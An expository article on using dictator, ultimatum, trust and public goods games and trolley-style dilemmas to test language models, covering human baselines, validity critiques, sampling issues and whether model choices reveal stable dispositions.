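# Economic games and moral dilemmas as tests of language models

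## The tasks and how a language model is made to take them

Economic games are short tasks in which people divide, send or pool money under fixed rules. Economists use them to measure how far, and in what direction, people depart from pure self-interest. Psychologists and philosophers use sacrificial dilemmas, stories such as the runaway trolley in which harming one person saves several. In the last few years, researchers have begun giving both kinds of task to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Some researchers want to know how a model would treat people if it handled their money or their safety. Others hope to use models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. Both groups need to know what an answer such as "I give $4" means when it comes from a program.

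### The games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. Researchers use the share given away as a measure of generosity. A player who cares only about their own money gives nothing.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The selfish prediction comes from reasoning backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who also cares only about money and foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. A proposer who makes a large offer may like fairness or may only fear rejection. As Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi explain in *Trust Games and Beyond* (2019), this is why experimenters also use the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot reject the offer.

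In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. In the version that the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995, both players start with $10 and the experimenter triples the amount sent. If the sender passes on $5, the receiver gets $15 and now holds $25. If the receiver then returns $6, the sender finishes with $11 and the receiver with $19, so both do better than if no money had moved. But the receiver doesn't have to return anything. A selfish receiver keeps everything, so a selfish sender who foresees this sends nothing, and both end with $10. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

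The public goods game is also common in work on language models. In Bin Tareaf's (2026) version, from *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, four players hold 20 points each and choose how many to put into a common pot. Each player then receives 0.4 points for every point in the pot. The group does best if everyone puts in everything, but each player individually does best by putting in nothing, because each point contributed returns only 0.4 points to the player who gave it.

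In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

### How people play

Real people's choices differ greatly from the selfish predictions. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games, which pooled the results of many experiments, found that players gave away about 28% on average and that 64% of them gave something. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered about 40% of the money and responders rejected 16% of the offers. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin,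 2011) pooled 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. Senders passed on about half of their money, and receivers returned 37% of the amount available to them.

Researchers usually compare a model's answers with these figures, but the 37% depends on what counts as available. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier working paper on 84 replications, divide the money returned by the money that reached the receiver after multiplication. A sender who passes on $5, which becomes $15, can then expect about $5.55 back, so trusting a stranger barely pays. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, also count the receiver's own starting money of 10 units. After a transfer of 5 units the receiver then holds 25, and returning 37% of that gives the sender 9.25 units instead of 5.55.

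Averages also hide how much the answers vary. Kovacs and colleagues ran the games with 7,236 people in samples representative of six rich countries. In the dictator game these people gave 43% on average, well above the pooled figure, but few gave that amount: 51% gave exactly half, 9% gave nothing and 8% gave everything. A model that gave about 43% every time would match the mean but not the distribution of people's choices.

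Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded every study in which the money was hypothetical. A language model's payoff is normally just a number in the text, so its games are of the kind they excluded.

### Sacrificial dilemmas

In the standard trolley case, which goes back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. A bystander can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge above the track next to a large man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but most people accept throwing the switch and most reject the push.

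Philosophers designed these cases to show where moral theories disagree, as Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) note in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. Utilitarian theories judge an act by its expected outcome, so they favour saving the five in both cases. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, and the usual example is using a person as a mere means. People may therefore judge the cases differently because the man's body is used to stop the trolley in the footbridge case, while the worker's death is a side effect of a plan that would work just as well if the side track were empty. Another possible explanation is personal force, since the bystander pushes the man with their own muscles but diverts the trolley with a lever. The two classic cases differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot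 settle which one affects people's judgments. Researchers need variants that separate the two, such as one in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the man.

Fränken and colleagues generated many such variants, with harms much milder than death. In one, an architect closes a well-loved park to renovate it. Their 100 human participants found an act less permissible when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and when the harm would not have happened anyway. It made no clear difference whether the person in the story acted or failed to prevent the harm.

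The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT opened in 2016, applied the problem to self-driving cars. In each scenario, a car's brakes have failed and it can stay in its lane or swerve, but either choice kills somebody. The two groups at risk vary in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they are people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, and in whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Visitors must pick one outcome. Because the features vary between scenarios, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choices. The site collected about 40 million decisions, and its format is easy to turn into text, which makes it a convenient test for models.

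### Putting the task to a model

Human participants bring their life experience to the laboratory, read the instructions and receive money for taking part. A model works from its training and the text it is given, which usually has two parts. The system prompt holds standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It may be empty, call the model a helpful assistant, or assign it a persona, meaning a character to play. The user's message then sets out the rules and asks for a decision.

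Researchers differ widely in how much they add at this stage. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. They then told the models to write out their beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount. Their "dictator game" also triples the money before it reaches the recipient, a variant that economists use as a control for the trust game. Giving therefore costs less relative to what the recipient gains, so the results are not comparable with the 28% from ordinary dictator games.

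Next comes chance. At each step the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random, with higher scores more likely. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the leader. The probability of token i with score z(i) is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens j. Suppose only "A" and "B" are in play and A's score is higher by 1. At temperature 1 the model answers A 73% of the time. At 0.7, the setting that Bin Tareaf used for most runs, the figure is 81%, and at 0.3, which Bin Tareaf tried as a variation, it is 97%. As the temperature nears zero, B disappears. So when a model's answers look more or less varied than a human crowd's, part of that variety comes from a number the experimenter typed in.

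The answer format matters too. In a forced choice, the model must reply with a letter, a number or one of two labels. This makes answers easy to count but invites response bias, a pull toward an answer because of its word, label or place, regardless of the question's content. Free text lets the model qualify its answer, but then a person or, often, a second model has to decide what the answer was. Bin Tareaf had the model return one action in a fixed format and let it add a reason, which the software stored but did not count. For dilemmas, researchers must also choose the exact question. "Is it permissible to push?", "Should she push?" and "Would you push?" are different questions, and the last is an odd one for a program that cannot physically act.

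Some replies contain no usable answer. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a model may respond to a trolley problem with a survey of ethical theories, or to a $10 game with an offer of $12. Xie and colleagues report a "valid response rate", the share of personas whose transfer stayed within the $10. Excluding invalid replies can change the result. If a model is asked about the footbridge dilemma 100 times and refuses 60 times, favours pushing 30 times and opposes it 10 times, it favours pushing in 75% of valid answers but 30% of all replies. Human subjects can also refuse, but they rarely do so this often.

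In two-player games, the same model often plays both sides. If it always proposes an even split, it never receives a low offer as responder, so researchers can't learn whether it would reject one. Bin Tareaf therefore also gave responders a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with twenty games at each level. Experimenters who work with people can use a similar technique called the strategy method, in which responders state in advance which offers they would accept.

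Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer, complicate these tests. An ordinary model forced to reply with one letter gives its answer in the first token. A reasoning model may first work out what a selfish player would do, identify the task as a well-known experiment, or revise its first answer, and chance affects every step. The strongest current models are reasoning models, but much of the published evidence comes from ordinary ones. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and small open models of the same period, and only one of the twelve models Bin Tareaf tested was a reasoning model.

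### Why 1,000 samples are not 1,000 subjects

Asking a model the same question 1,000 times costs little, but the answers are all draws from a single probability distribution. The model's internal settings, the prompt and the temperature fix that distribution in advance. The results therefore differ from those of a large experiment in the usual sense, in which 1,000 participants would vary in upbringing, mood and wealth. The nearest human equivalent would be one person who answers 1,000 times and forgets each occasion before the next.

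Repeated samples give a good estimate of how one model answers one wording of a question. If a model chooses the switch 70% of the time, the share in 1,000 samples will usually be within 3 percentage points of that. The samples don't show how other models would answer, or how the same model would answer a different wording. A significance test that treats them as 1,000 independent subjects will make trivial differences look reliable.

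Researchers who study people face the problem on a smaller scale. In *How facemasks shape trust in social interactions*, a 2025 trust-game experiment, each receiver answered once for every amount the sender might pass on, and the researchers used a regression that allows for correlated answers from the same person. Oosterbeek and colleagues went further and counted each experiment in one place as a single data point, however many people took part. Bin Tareaf applies a similar rule to models, treating results from conditions with two runs of 50 games each as descriptive only, because two runs cannot support a statistical test.

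Personas only partly solve this. They change the prompt and so vary the answers, but that variation reflects what one model associates with a 60-year-old farmer or a young analyst. Even a dozen different models amount to fewer than a dozen independent subjects, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

### Terms for judging a measurement

A disposition is a lasting tendency to choose in a certain way across situations that share the relevant features. For example, someone has a disposition to give a stranger about a third of the money if they still give about a third when the sum changes from $10 to $50 and "Player B" becomes "the other participant". A value is a disposition that reflects a general principle and shows up in choices beyond the task used to measure it. Someone who splits money evenly because they believe in fairness should also be fair when dividing chores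 or credit for joint work.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it, or using an equivalent one, gives the same result, as when a person gives the same amount in the dictator game in March and again in April. Repeating a prompt can be a trivial test of a language model, because at a temperature near zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a more meaningful test is to describe the same game in different words.

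Construct validity is whether a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. One example, from Johnson and Mislin's working paper, is a survey question that asks whether "most people can be trusted". Respondents have nothing at stake, they may be thinking of neighbours or of strangers, and some evidence suggests that their answers reflect how trustworthy a society is rather than how trusting it is. External validity is whether a result in the test predicts behaviour outside it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) recall in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* that people agree a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver if that saves more lives, but would not want to own such a car, so their moral judgments would not correctly predict sales.

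Models often give sensible-looking answers to these tasks, but researchers dispute what the answers show. One view is that a model that keeps splitting the money evenly has learned a disposition to do so, perhaps even a value, in training. Another is that it is imitating the human subjects it has read about, or recalling published results. A third possibility is that the answer depends mostly on the task's wording and format. Economists and psychologists were arguing over similar doubts about human answers long before anyone gave the tasks to a machine.

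## What the tasks measure in people, and where they fail

Economists usually explain giving in the dictator game by saying that people care about others' payoffs as well as their own. In the mathematical models of inequity aversion by Fehr and Schmidt (1999) and Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), players like money but dislike ending up with more than the other person, so some of them give part of it away. On this reading, the size of a gift reflects something lasting about the giver. Several experimenters have tested this idea by changing features of the game that should not affect giving if the idea is right.

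### Giving when taking is allowed

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) varied what the dictator was allowed to do in games played by undergraduates at the University of Maryland. In the baseline game, every player received $5, and the dictator received another $5 and could pass on any part of it. Dictators in a second group had the added option of taking $1 from the other player. A third group could give or take up to $5. A fourth had the same choices as the third, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

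| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the usual reading. Someone who gives $1 in the baseline game could have kept everything, so they evidently prefer giving $1 to giving nothing. If they care only about who ends up with how much, the option to take a dollar cannot reverse that preference. Nor should they start taking, because a person who dislikes being ahead will dislike being further ahead even more. The share of givers should therefore have stayed near 71%, but it halved.

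Nicholas Bardsley had already run a similar experiment, in which dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. His paper, *Dictator game giving* (2008), reported that the option to take could lead dictators to take money instead of giving it, and suggested that giving may be an artefact of the experiment.

List's own explanation is that people infer from the available options which social norm applies. In the ordinary game, someone in authority has just handed the player money and asks whether they would like to share it. Giving nothing is the greediest option. When the player can also take money from the recipient, giving nothing is in the middle of the range and looks decent. A gift in the ordinary game may therefore come from concern for the recipient or from a wish not to look greedy, and researchers can't tell which from the amount alone.

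These results do not show that people are selfish. A selfish dictator in the third group would have taken the full $5, and many did not. In the fourth group, two thirds neither gave nor took, although they could have taken $5 from a stranger without penalty. Defenders of social preferences can reply that people do care about others, but that their concern depends on who seems entitled to the money. Being allowed to take money may suggest to a player that it is theirs, while half an hour of mail sorting gives the other person a claim to it. This is a reasonable defence of the view that people care about others, but it concedes that the game does not measure how much they care, because if the same people would give $1.33 on average under one set of rules and take $2.48 under another, neither figure measures their altruism.

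### Scrutiny and quiet exits

In the 1990s, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran "double-blind" dictator games, in which not even the experimenter could find out what a given player had done. Giving fell sharply, and most players kept everything. Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002) had dictators earn their money by answering quiz questions, and giving almost disappeared when the games were also double-blind.

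Jason Dana and colleagues (2006) offered players a way out of a $10 dictator game. They could take $9 and leave, and the other person would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. About a third accepted. Leaving makes sense for someone who doesn't want to share but also doesn't want to let anyone down. Someone who cared only about payoffs would stay, because a selfish player could keep all $10 and a generous one could give away $1 and still have $9. When the recipients would never hear of the game either way, only one player in 24 paid to leave. Edward Lazear and colleagues similarly found that the share of people who gave fell from 61% to 23% when players could opt out for a small fee.

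Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, put such findings into a simple model. A person i chooses the action a that gives the highest total of

U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v).

W is the satisfaction from money, which depends on the action and on the stakes, v. M is the moral cost or benefit of the action. It depends on the stakes, because a larger sum can do the other person more harm, on the strength of the social norm against the action, n, and on how closely others are watching, s. Suppose keeping all the money instead of giving away $3 feels as bad as losing $4 when an experimenter is watching, but only as bad as losing $1 when nobody is. The same person, with the same values, would then give away the $3 in the laboratory but keep it where nobody is watching.

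Levitt and List argue that laboratories differ from ordinary life in the moral considerations they raise, how closely people are watched, the context of the decision, who volunteers and how much money is at stake. Scrutiny is their clearest case, because participants know that a researcher will record and study what they do. Psychologists have long worried about this, and Levitt and List quote a 1908 warning about the subject's "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator". They expect people to be more generous in the laboratory than where nobody is watching. They also expect money to matter more as the stakes rise, and Andersen and colleagues later found such an effect for rejections in the ultimatum game.

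Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran a dictator game outside the laboratory, among strangers who did not know they were in a study, and none of them gave anything. The blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* concluded that "all" of the giving in dictator games comes from people knowing that they are in an experiment, though it added that this was one study of one population.

That conclusion is too strong. Even under double-blind conditions, some players gave to strangers. People are also often watched outside the laboratory, by colleagues, neighbours or charity collectors. The economist Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List that most experiments test general theories and need not resemble any particular market. Levitt and List accept part of this, saying that a first test of a theory may rightly use an artificial setting. But the defence does not help a researcher who wants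 to use a dictator-game score to measure how generous somebody is. In a later paper, *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List concluded that economists could not settle the dispute without more field experiments linking the laboratory to the settings they care about.

### Do the games predict behaviour?

A direct way to test whether games predict how people act outside the lab is to observe the same people in both settings. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, did this more systematically than anyone before them. Their 2015 working paper of the same title describes the design. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, for three sessions in one week. In the first, participants reported how often they had done things such as giving money to charity or carrying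 a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played seven games for real money: dictator, ultimatum and trust games in two versions each, and a public goods game. In the third, they did an unrelated task and received £30 in cash. On the way out, each met one of five staged situations, in which a research assistant asked for help with some boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

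The seven games produced eight kinds of decision, so there were 40 possible correlations with behaviour in the five situations. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the published article, only one of the 40 was statistically significant, and it did not remain so after a correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about two significant correlations before correction. The games did little better at predicting past behaviour. In the working paper, three of the eight decisions correlated with people's reports of their own good deeds, and none of these correlations exceeded 0.2.

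These figures are less decisive than they look, because only 44 to 73 people faced each situation. With groups of that size, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.23 to 0.30 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually have missed a weak but real link. In the boxes situation, 88% of people helped, leaving about six refusals to predict. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) provides better evidence by reviewing earlier studies. In that literature, 39.7% of the correlations were significant and the average was 0.14, which means the game accounts for about 2% of the differences in people's behaviour. Even 2% may be an overestimate, because researchers publish positive results more readily than null ones.

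In the London data, about two thirds of the correlations between different game decisions were significant and a few exceeded 0.4, so the scores weren't just noise. They may reflect participants' attitudes towards sharing, or their views about how one ought to behave in an experiment about sharing.

Some evidence supports the games. Benz and Meier compared what people gave to charity in an experiment with what the same people gave in a real setting. People gave more in the experiment, as Levitt and List would expect. But those who gave more there also tended to give more outside it, so a test can overstate everyone's generosity and still rank people correctly.

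The strongest evidence that a game can predict conduct well comes from Wang and Navarro-Martinez. They ran three experiments with 440 people in Barcelona, who played a dictator game and a few days later met a charity collector in a campus square. Gifts to another student in the standard game correlated at 0.21 with donations in the square. Replacing the student with a charity did not improve this. When participants also had to earn the money first, the correlation rose by 0.40. When they handed over the money in person to someone with a collection bucket, it reached 0.65, which is very high for two separate acts.

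The game predicted donations so well because the researchers had changed it until it was almost the same situation as the one it predicted. They also emailed everyone about volunteering and recorded who followed the links. The changes to the game did not make it better at predicting this interest in volunteering. An economist can therefore build a useful game to forecast donations to a street collector, but its score is not a general measure of kindness.

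It is also unclear what the standard games should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 named a real-world setting to which the games should apply. The settings fell into 22 categories, including household life, charity, tipping and military action. With so many possible settings, a researcher can blame a failed prediction on the choice of setting and explain a successful one afterwards.

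### What a sacrificial answer expresses

Psychologists commonly call a person's answer to a trolley dilemma "utilitarian" if they would sacrifice one person to save five, but the dilemma tests only their willingness to harm someone else for a good result. Utilitarianism also requires people to count everyone's welfare equally, including that of distant strangers, and to make large personal sacrifices when others would gain more.

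In *"Utilitarian" judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas...*, Guy Kahane and colleagues (2015) tested whether approval of sacrificing some people to save more goes with equal concern for everyone's welfare. Across four studies, they compared people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with their other attitudes and choices. People who approved of more sacrifices were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business, scored higher on psychopathic traits within the normal range and were more inclined to endorse egoism. They also gave less to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. Approval of trolley-style sacrifices did not predict utilitarian answers to questions about helping distant people in need or sacrificing one's own interests, even when the questions spelled out the utilitarian reason.

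Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) found part of the same pattern in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They gave ten dilemmas to 208 students, and approval of the sacrifice was weakly correlated with psychopathic traits (0.24) and with lower empathic concern (−0.14). Most people who would divert the trolley are not callous, but a high score can reflect either concern for the five people saved or little concern for the one sacrificed.

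Paul Conway and colleagues replied in 2018 that a better method, process dissociation, can separate these motives. It adds dilemmas in which the harm outweighs the benefit, such as killing someone to prevent a minor injury. Let R1 be the share of these dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and R2 the same share for dilemmas in which the harm would save more people. Concern for outcomes is U = R1 − R2, and aversion to harm is D = R2 / (1 − U).

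Suppose Anna and Ben each approve 80% of the sacrifices that save more people, so R2 is 0.2 for both and an ordinary test gives them the same score. Anna rejects the pointless harms 90% of the time and Ben only 40%. Anna's U is 0.7 and her D is about 0.67, while Ben's are 0.2 and 0.25. Anna dislikes harm but accepts it when it saves more people, whereas Ben doesn't care much about either the harm or the number saved. Conway and colleagues used such scores to argue that sacrificial judgments partly reflect concern for the greater good.

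This shows that the dilemmas measure more than callousness, but it doesn't fully justify the label "utilitarian." Someone may care a great deal about the number of deaths in a story and still see no duty to help strangers abroad. Kahane and colleagues later built a questionnaire that scores willingness to harm separately from impartial concern for others.

Christopher Bauman and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, argue that trolley problems do badly on three kinds of realism: whether participants take the situation seriously, whether it resembles events in ordinary life, and whether it sets off the same mental processes as those events. People find the problems funny, almost nobody faces anything like them, and a puzzle about a large man on a bridge may not engage the thinking that people use when they decide whether to break a promise or report a colleague.

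Defenders accept that the dilemmas are strange but still find them useful. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene argued in 2019 that the dilemmas are best at exposing the processes behind moral judgment, and that critics who expect them to forecast behaviour misunderstand them. A bare story lets the researcher change one feature at a time, which real events do not allow. This makes trolley cases useful for studying why people judge pushing someone differently from flipping a switch, but it gives little reason to read one person's answers as a description of their character.

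### One mouse or five

Bostyn and colleagues tested whether people choose differently when a dilemma seems real. One or two weeks after answering the ten dilemmas online, 192 students came to a laboratory one at a time. They saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, both wired to an electroshock machine. An experimenter told them that a very painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same scene and said whether they would press the button.

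In the hypothetical version 34% declined to press, but only 16% did in the real one, so people were more willing to sacrifice the one mouse when they thought real animals might suffer. Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted what people said they would do in the hypothetical version. Each extra unit of approval for sacrifice multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14. For the real choice the multiplier was 1.35, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. However, students who had approved of more sacrifices in the dilemmas pressed faster, doubted themselves less and felt less uncomfortable.

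The study supports its claim about average behaviour better than its claim about prediction. Only about 31 people declined to press in the real version, so the estimate of the multiplier is imprecise. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 found for the hypothetical mice. The comparison was also uneven, because the hypothetical group answered the mouse question straight after the ten dilemmas and in the same written form, while the others made their decision at least a week apart from the dilemmas.

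Another difficulty is that the students may not have believed the shocks were real. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they gave an average of 55%. Bostyn and colleagues reply that most students felt very uncomfortable, that only 12 were certain the shocks were fake, and that excluding the sceptics did not change the results.

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out that they had compared real and hypothetical trolley problems earlier, and that the new study had changed the victims to mice and the harm to a shock. People's answers about killing a person may not predict whether they would shock a mouse, even if those answers do predict other choices about people.

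Later experiments returned to human victims. In *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), by a team that again included Roets, 438 participants faced a real choice between letting two people receive painful but minor shocks and shocking a third person instead. A later version of the paper, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, reports that hypothetical answers predicted the real choice moderately well. But when participants faced the choice a second time, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. The standard dilemmas don't let people do this, because each happens once and the victims die. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) replaced the shocks with other participants' earnings, and found that trolley answers from four to five years earlier were a statistically significant predictor of choices about this money.

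The evidence now favours some link between hypothetical and real choices, and the null result with the mice looks like the exception. But average choices can still shift with the conditions. Real stakes made people more willing to sacrifice the mouse, while the absence of observers made them less generous in dictator games, so no single correction can be applied to laboratory answers to predict conduct.

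### Six separate problems

These problems often occur together, but they are distinct, and a remedy for one may leave the others in place.

1. Demand effects: people do what they think the experimenter expects, or what looks good to an observer. Double-blind procedures reduce this problem, though players may still want to look decent to themselves.

2. Ambiguous motive: different reasons lead to the same choice. More answers of the same kind don't help, so researchers need extra conditions in which the motives would lead to different choices, such as an exit option or a pointless harm.

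3. Sensitivity to framing: the choice changes with the wording, the range of options or the source of the money, although the feature that the test is supposed to measure has stayed the same.

4. Hypothetical stakes: nobody gains or suffers because of the answer. People may then report what they approve of, or guess wrongly what they would do.

5. Weak prediction of conduct: the score says little about what the same person does elsewhere. This can happen even when the stakes in the test are real, as in the London games.

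6. Mislabelled construct: the score measures something, but under the wrong name, as when researchers call a tolerance for harming others "utilitarian". Such a score can be perfectly repeatable and can even predict behaviour, so neither quality shows that the label is right.

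## The view that the choices show a model's own dispositions

Economists cannot observe what people prefer, so they record what people choose and look for a function that would produce the same choices. Some researchers now do this with language models. Their case for saying that a model has dispositions of its own runs as follows:

1. A model's choices are consistent with one another and differ from other models' choices, so a preference function can summarise them.
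2. That function also predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit it.
3. Having a disposition means nothing more than choosing in such a regular, predictable way. The model therefore has one.

The view that a model's choices show its own dispositions doesn't imply that the model feels generous or wants anything, and it leaves open how those dispositions arose. A child who shares sweets because her parents always did has a disposition to share. Similarly, a model that learned from its training text to split things evenly might have a disposition to do so.

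The argument also avoids much of the dispute over motives in the dictator game, because it depends mainly on prediction. A function can predict how much someone gives whether they care about the recipient or only want to look decent. But these motives lead to different choices once taking is allowed or nobody is watching, so a function fitted to one version of the game may not predict choices in another.

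### ChatGPT and 88,595 people

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people in six games, and several later studies reuse their design. The games were the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, a five-round prisoner's dilemma, and a "bomb risk" game. In the bomb game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each, but loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. Each model played each role 30 times in separate sessions, for fictitious money. The human data came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students, who had played on a classroom website.

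GPT-4 gave away exactly $50 of $100 in every dictator game, even at a temperature of 1, which allows answers to vary. GPT-3.5 gave about $35 on average and the students about $26. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in 92% of sessions, GPT-3.5 in 77%, and people in 45%.

The "Turing test" of the title pairs one choice from the model with one from the human data, and the choice that is more common among humans wins. GPT-4 won or tied more often than a randomly chosen person did. This is weaker evidence of human likeness than it sounds, because a model that always made the most common human choice would never lose, even though the choices of a group of people vary.

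For the argument about dispositions, the more important step is the preference function that Mei and colleagues fitted:

U = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff.

A player with b = 1 is selfish, one with b = 0 cares only about the partner, and one with b = 0.5 wants the largest combined payoff. For each value of b, Mei and colleagues calculated the best result a player could expect against human partners and measured how far the choices fell short of it. The shortfall was smallest at b = 0.5 for both models and at 0.6 for people, and GPT-4 fitted its function most closely. The researchers suggested that others could use the function to predict what AI systems do in new settings.

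The close fit is partly an artefact of the function. The two payoffs in a dictator game always add up to $100, so at b = 0.5 every split is equally good, and the function would have fitted a gift of $5 or $95 as well as it fits GPT-4's gift of $50. The best-fitting value of b also changed with the game, and in the ultimatum game it was 1, which is pure selfishness. Mei and colleagues therefore tried a second function, which takes the square root of each payoff before weighting it. Extra money then matters less to a player who already has a lot, so b = 0.5 favours an exactly even split.

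### What an even split reveals

The inequity-aversion function of Fehr and Schmidt shows how little a single answer can establish. For two players it is

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which the player is behind) − β × (amount by which the player is ahead).

Suppose a dictator has $10 to split, and set α at zero for simplicity.

| Gift | Own payoff | Position | U if β = 0.4 | U if β = 0.6 | U if β = 0.9 |
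|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $10 ahead | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| $2 | $8 | $6 ahead | 5.6 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| $5 | $5 | level | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| $6 | $4 | $2 behind | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Giving away $1 shrinks the dictator's lead by $2, so giving is worthwhile when 2β is greater than 1, and the dictator goes on giving until the payoffs are level. A dictator therefore splits the money evenly if β is above 0.5 and keeps all of it if β is below 0.5. An even split puts a lower bound on β but is consistent with both 0.6 and 0.9. It is also consistent with a player who follows the rule "split it down the middle" without weighing the payoffs.

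The function also cannot explain a gift of more than half. Once the payoffs are equal, giving another dollar costs the giver $1 and leaves it $2 behind the recipient, and no α of zero or more makes that attractive. Some models give away more than half, so a researcher must either use another function for them or say that they like having less than the recipient.

Changing the price of giving helps to separate these possibilities. If the recipient gets m dollars for each dollar given, each dollar given shrinks the giver's lead by 1 + m dollars, so giving is worthwhile when β exceeds 1/(1 + m). That threshold is 0.25 when the experimenter triples the gift and 0.75 when only a third of it arrives. A player with β = 0.6 therefore gives until the payoffs are equal in the first case and keeps everything in the second, whereas a player who follows a rule of always halving the money gives $5 in both.

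Choices in the ultimatum game put an upper limit on α. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play the dictator and ultimatum games 100 times each. As dictator, it gave away $50 of $100 every time, and as responder, it was willing to accept $1 every time. Accepting $1 is worth 1 − 98α, because it leaves the responder $98 behind, and rejecting is worth 0. So α can be at most about 0.01, while β must be at least 0.5 because the model gave away half as dictator.

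A player with these numbers dislikes being ahead but hardly minds being behind, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind bothers people at least as much as being ahead. Someone who thinks the choices show dispositions can cite this difference as a stable profile that belongs to the model and not to its human sources. A sceptic can answer that GPT-4o gave the textbook answer as responder and the polite answer as dictator. The function fits the choices under either description, and only further games could show which one predicts better.

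### Does any function fit?

Researchers can ask whether any utility function describes a model's choices before they ask which one does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Afriat's 1967 theorem that some utility function explains a finite set of choices from budgets if and only if the choices satisfy a consistency condition called the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

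For example, the condition rules out the following choices by a player who divides 100 points with someone else. In round one, each point kept is worth $2 and each point given is worth $1, and the player keeps $40 and gives $80. In round two the values are reversed, and the player keeps $80 and gives $40. In each round, the player could have produced the other round's split with only 80 of the 100 points. Nobody with fixed preferences would choose like this. Economists measure consistency with an index that is 1 for perfectly consistent choices and 0.8 in this example.

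Wang and colleagues gave four models 25 rounds of this task with varying point values, and repeated the series 100 times. The average scores were 0.999 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.994 for both GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, and 0.968 for a small Llama model. Averages in comparable experiments with people range from 0.860 to 0.967. Simulated players who chose at random scored significantly lower than all four models.

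Some preference function fits these models' choices very well, but a simple rule is enough to get a high score. A player who always keeps everything, always equalizes the payoffs, or always hands over 50 points scores a perfect 1. The index also doesn't detect a change of preferences between series, so a model can be consistent in every role it is given and still prefer different things in each. When Wang and colleagues told the models to act as, say, a woman or a mathematician, none of these personas significantly changed the consistency scores, but personas changed the choices in 36% of the comparisons in the games.

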